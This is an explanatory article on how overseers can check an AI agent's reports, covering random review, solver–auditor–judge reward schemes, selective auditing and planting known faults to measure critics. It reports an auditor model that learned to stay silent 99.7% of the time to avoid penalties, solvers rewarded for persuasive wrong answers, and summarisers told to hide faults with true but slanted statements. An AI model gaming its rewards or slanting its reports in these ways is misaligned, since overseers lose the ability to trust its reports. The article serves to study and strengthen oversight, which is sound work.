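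If the aim is to estimate overall accuracy, the engineer can group claims by the model's stated confidence and check some from each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this by using 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's score on a set of exam questions. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with the same number of questions from each group and 2.5 with numbers proportional to group size. An ideal allocation, which can't be known in advance, only reduced the error to 2.4.

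Checking the report's claims can't reveal an omitted trial, so the engineer should reserve one or two checks for the agent's saved files. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in company audits, similarly warns that auditors can't rely on confirming the debts recorded in a company's books to reveal unrecorded ones. An older version of the standard required every item to have a chance of selection, which here would include every trial the agent saved.

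### Random review of what the critic passes

A company that reviews thousands of answers can also use random checks to train the critic. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for doing this. One model, the solver, submits an answer or declines to. A second model, the auditor, flags answers that it thinks are wrong. A judge, who may be a person, reviews every flagged answer and also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees it.

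| Auditor's decision | Judge's verdict | Effect on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Wrong | The auditor gains and the solver loses. |
| Flagged | Right | The auditor loses and the solver keeps its normal reward. |
| Not flagged | Wrong | The solver loses, and so does the auditor. |
| Not flagged | Right | Neither loses. |

If the judge doesn't review an answer, the solver keeps its normal reward, but nobody should record the answer as verified.

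Without the random reviews, an auditor could avoid every penalty by never flagging anything. Agarwal and colleagues saw something like this when they trained two copies of a small coding model as solver and auditor. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor gained 1 point for catching a bug, lost 0.15 points for proposing a test that missed the bug, and lost nothing for staying silent. Partway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time.

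Agarwal and colleagues explain that the auditor had too little incentive to keep checking as correct code became more common. But about 60% of the solver's answers to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training, so the lack of a penalty for silence may have mattered more.

The auditor needs the right rewards even if the solver is punished heavily when caught. In the paper's basic model, suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for each audit. The solver gains 0.5 from a persuasive wrong answer and loses 2 if the auditor catches it. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour on its own when 60% of answers are right and the auditor checks 25% of them. If the solver's penalty doubles, the auditor checks only 12.5% of answers, and the share that are right stays at 60%. The heavier penalty lets the auditor check less without making wrong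 answers worthwhile. This balance isn't stable, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the rewards during training.

With random review, a wrong answer can be checked even if the auditor doesn't flag it. If the judge is accurate, the solver has reason to avoid wrong answers when the penalty times the chance of review exceeds the gain. If ρ is 5% and the auditor flags nothing, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. If the auditor flags 70% of wrong answers, a penalty of 1.4 times the gain is enough. An auditor that mostly flags right answers, or a judge who makes many mistakes, can reverse the incentive.

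The judged answers are a biased sample because flagged answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 60 of those wrong. The judge also reviews 45 of the 900 unflagged answers (ρ = 5%) and finds three wrong. Each of those 45 represents 20 unflagged answers, so the estimate is 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 wrong answers in 1,000, or 12%. The error rate among the judged answers alone is much higher, at 63 of 145, or 43%. One more error among the 45 would raise the estimate by two percentage points, so a small ρ saves work but makes the estimate less precise.

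The screening scheme itself is untested. The coding experiments used automatic tests to decide which answers were right, and each version had only one training run.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to adjust how much a person reviews. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score, and the person reviews every decision below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. The threshold rises sharply when a random check finds an error and falls slightly when a review below the threshold finds one. If the target is to let 10% of errors escape and the random share is 5%, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall, because each error found by a random check represents about twenty errors above the threshold.

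Over a long run, the share of errors that escape review settles near the target even if the confidence scores are poor. But the guarantee is loose until there have been many errors. With one reasonable setting, the share is within ten percentage points of the target after 300 errors and within one point after 3,000. The method therefore suits a steady stream of decisions better than a single report, and it assumes that the reviewer is always right.

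Bad confidence scores can also eliminate the saving in review work. If even one error has the highest possible confidence, no method of this kind can be guaranteed to skip more than 10% of reviews on an adversarial sequence, and an overseer could skip that many by choosing one decision in ten at random. This is a reason not to let the model under review supply its own confidence score.

### Planting faults of known size

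These calculations depend on how often a critic finds faults and how often a reviewer checks them correctly. Zhang and colleagues leave users of their theorems to supply such rates. The most direct way to measure them is to plant known faults in ordinary reports.

The planted errors have to be hard enough that models miss some of them. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models soon caught nearly all of them, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. For example, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how one paper calculated its main measure. Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 final errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One of the seven was a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

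Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but pooling different models revealed many. An engineer who can pay for a second critic should therefore choose a different model from the first.

Catch rates also depend on the kind of fault. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on the function and the model. For one function, the reviewers complained about a sorting assumption in all five reviews but missed the planted bug and approved the code. A test that counted any complaint as a catch would have scored all five reviews as successful.

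For the pipe report, an organiser could change one important number in some copies, introduce the same small error into 20 claims in others, and remove an unfavourable trial from the rest. Each kind of fault needs its own score, and a reviewer should get credit only for naming the one planted.

Some reports should have no planted faults, so the organiser can count false alarms. Litvak didn't count them, and nobody knows how many of the best system's 512 comments were right. A report with no planted faults may still contain real ones, so someone has to check each alarm before calling it false.

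Repeated runs on the same few reports provide less evidence than they seem to. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran AI code reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One arrangement found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. The difference looked significant when Kwon treated the runs as independent (p = 0.017), but not after correcting for the repeated cases (p = 0.0625). Planting faults in 24 different reports is therefore better than planting them in eight reports and reviewing each three times.

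A good score on planted faults may still overstate performance on real ones. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers. An organiser can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and a model may make others.

### Comparing ways of selecting evidence

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported that AI critics caught substantially more planted bugs than people paid to review code. This is a good reason to try a critic, but it doesn't show that a reviewer with one will do better in the same amount of time. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers took an average of 42 minutes without an automated review and 56 with one, though times varied too much for the difference to be significant. Even reviewers given a complete list of the planted faults took 57 minutes, because they still had to read and check it.

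A fair test would give every reviewer the same reports, access to the same saved record and one hour. One group would choose its own checks, a second would start from a model's summary, a third would check items drawn at random, and a fourth would combine a critic's list with random checks. Time spent reading the summary or the list would count towards the hour. The test would need about 90 faulty reports per group to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 50% and 70%.

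The organiser should also calculate the score of someone who accepts whatever the assistant recommends. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5. Those who hadn't first read arguments for both answers were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone, so on average they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

Average accuracy can rise even when reviewers rely too much on the assistant, so the cases the assistant gets wrong need a separate score. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of reports. With its help, reviewers improve from 80% to 90% accuracy on the reports it gets right but fall from 60% to 20% on those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 78% to 83%, but they catch only a third as many of the assistant's mistakes as before.

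*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) separates the effects of correct and incorrect AI recommendations on people checking requirements for court judgments. Reviewers caught most of the incorrect recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the incorrect ones they accepted. That trade may be acceptable when all errors are about equally harmful, but it is much less acceptable if the assistant's rare mistakes are the dangerous ones.

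It also helps to record whether reviewers saw the fault and whether they acted on it, because better selection does little if reviewers see the fault and accept the work anyway. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers, in which the choice of method had a larger effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on how well they corrected it.

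The organiser should then repeat the test with a summariser told to hide the planted fault. This summariser may use only true statements and verbatim quotes, and its summaries should be as long as the honest ones. Reviewers should be told that some summaries are slanted, but not which ones. If they catch 60% of faults with honest summaries and 20% with slanted ones, the review depends heavily on the summariser's honesty. The gap could be larger in practice, because a model told to hide a fault may be less skilled at it than one trained to win approval.

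Comparing two review procedures on a fixed batch may require known answers for only some of the reports. If the procedures give the same verdict on 360 of 400 reports, only the other 40 can show which is more accurate. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) studies how many answers an organiser must obtain to be sure of having chosen a procedure that is close to the best. Sometimes one answer would be enough, but the organiser can't know which one. In the worst cases, with 40 reports unresolved, any valid search needs at least 20.5 answers on average. The result applies only to that batch, and the better procedure may still make many errors.

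### Signs that a review is failing

Some problems appear in the review's own records, so an overseer can look for them between tests:

- Confidence rises while accuracy stays flat, as happened with the new display in the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.
- The critic flags less and less, but random checks find as many faults as before. It may be learning that silence is safe.
- Claims on the critic's list are wrong no more often than claims drawn at random. The list is then adding nothing. If they are wrong less often, the critic may be hiding faults or sharing the agent's blind spots.
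- Different reviewers comment on the same few passages, all of which the assistant had pointed out.
- The model's approval rate rises after further training, but its accuracy on tasks with known answers doesn't.
- Reviewers catch altered numbers but never report that something is missing. They may be checking only what the report contains, in which case more checks of the same kind won't help.
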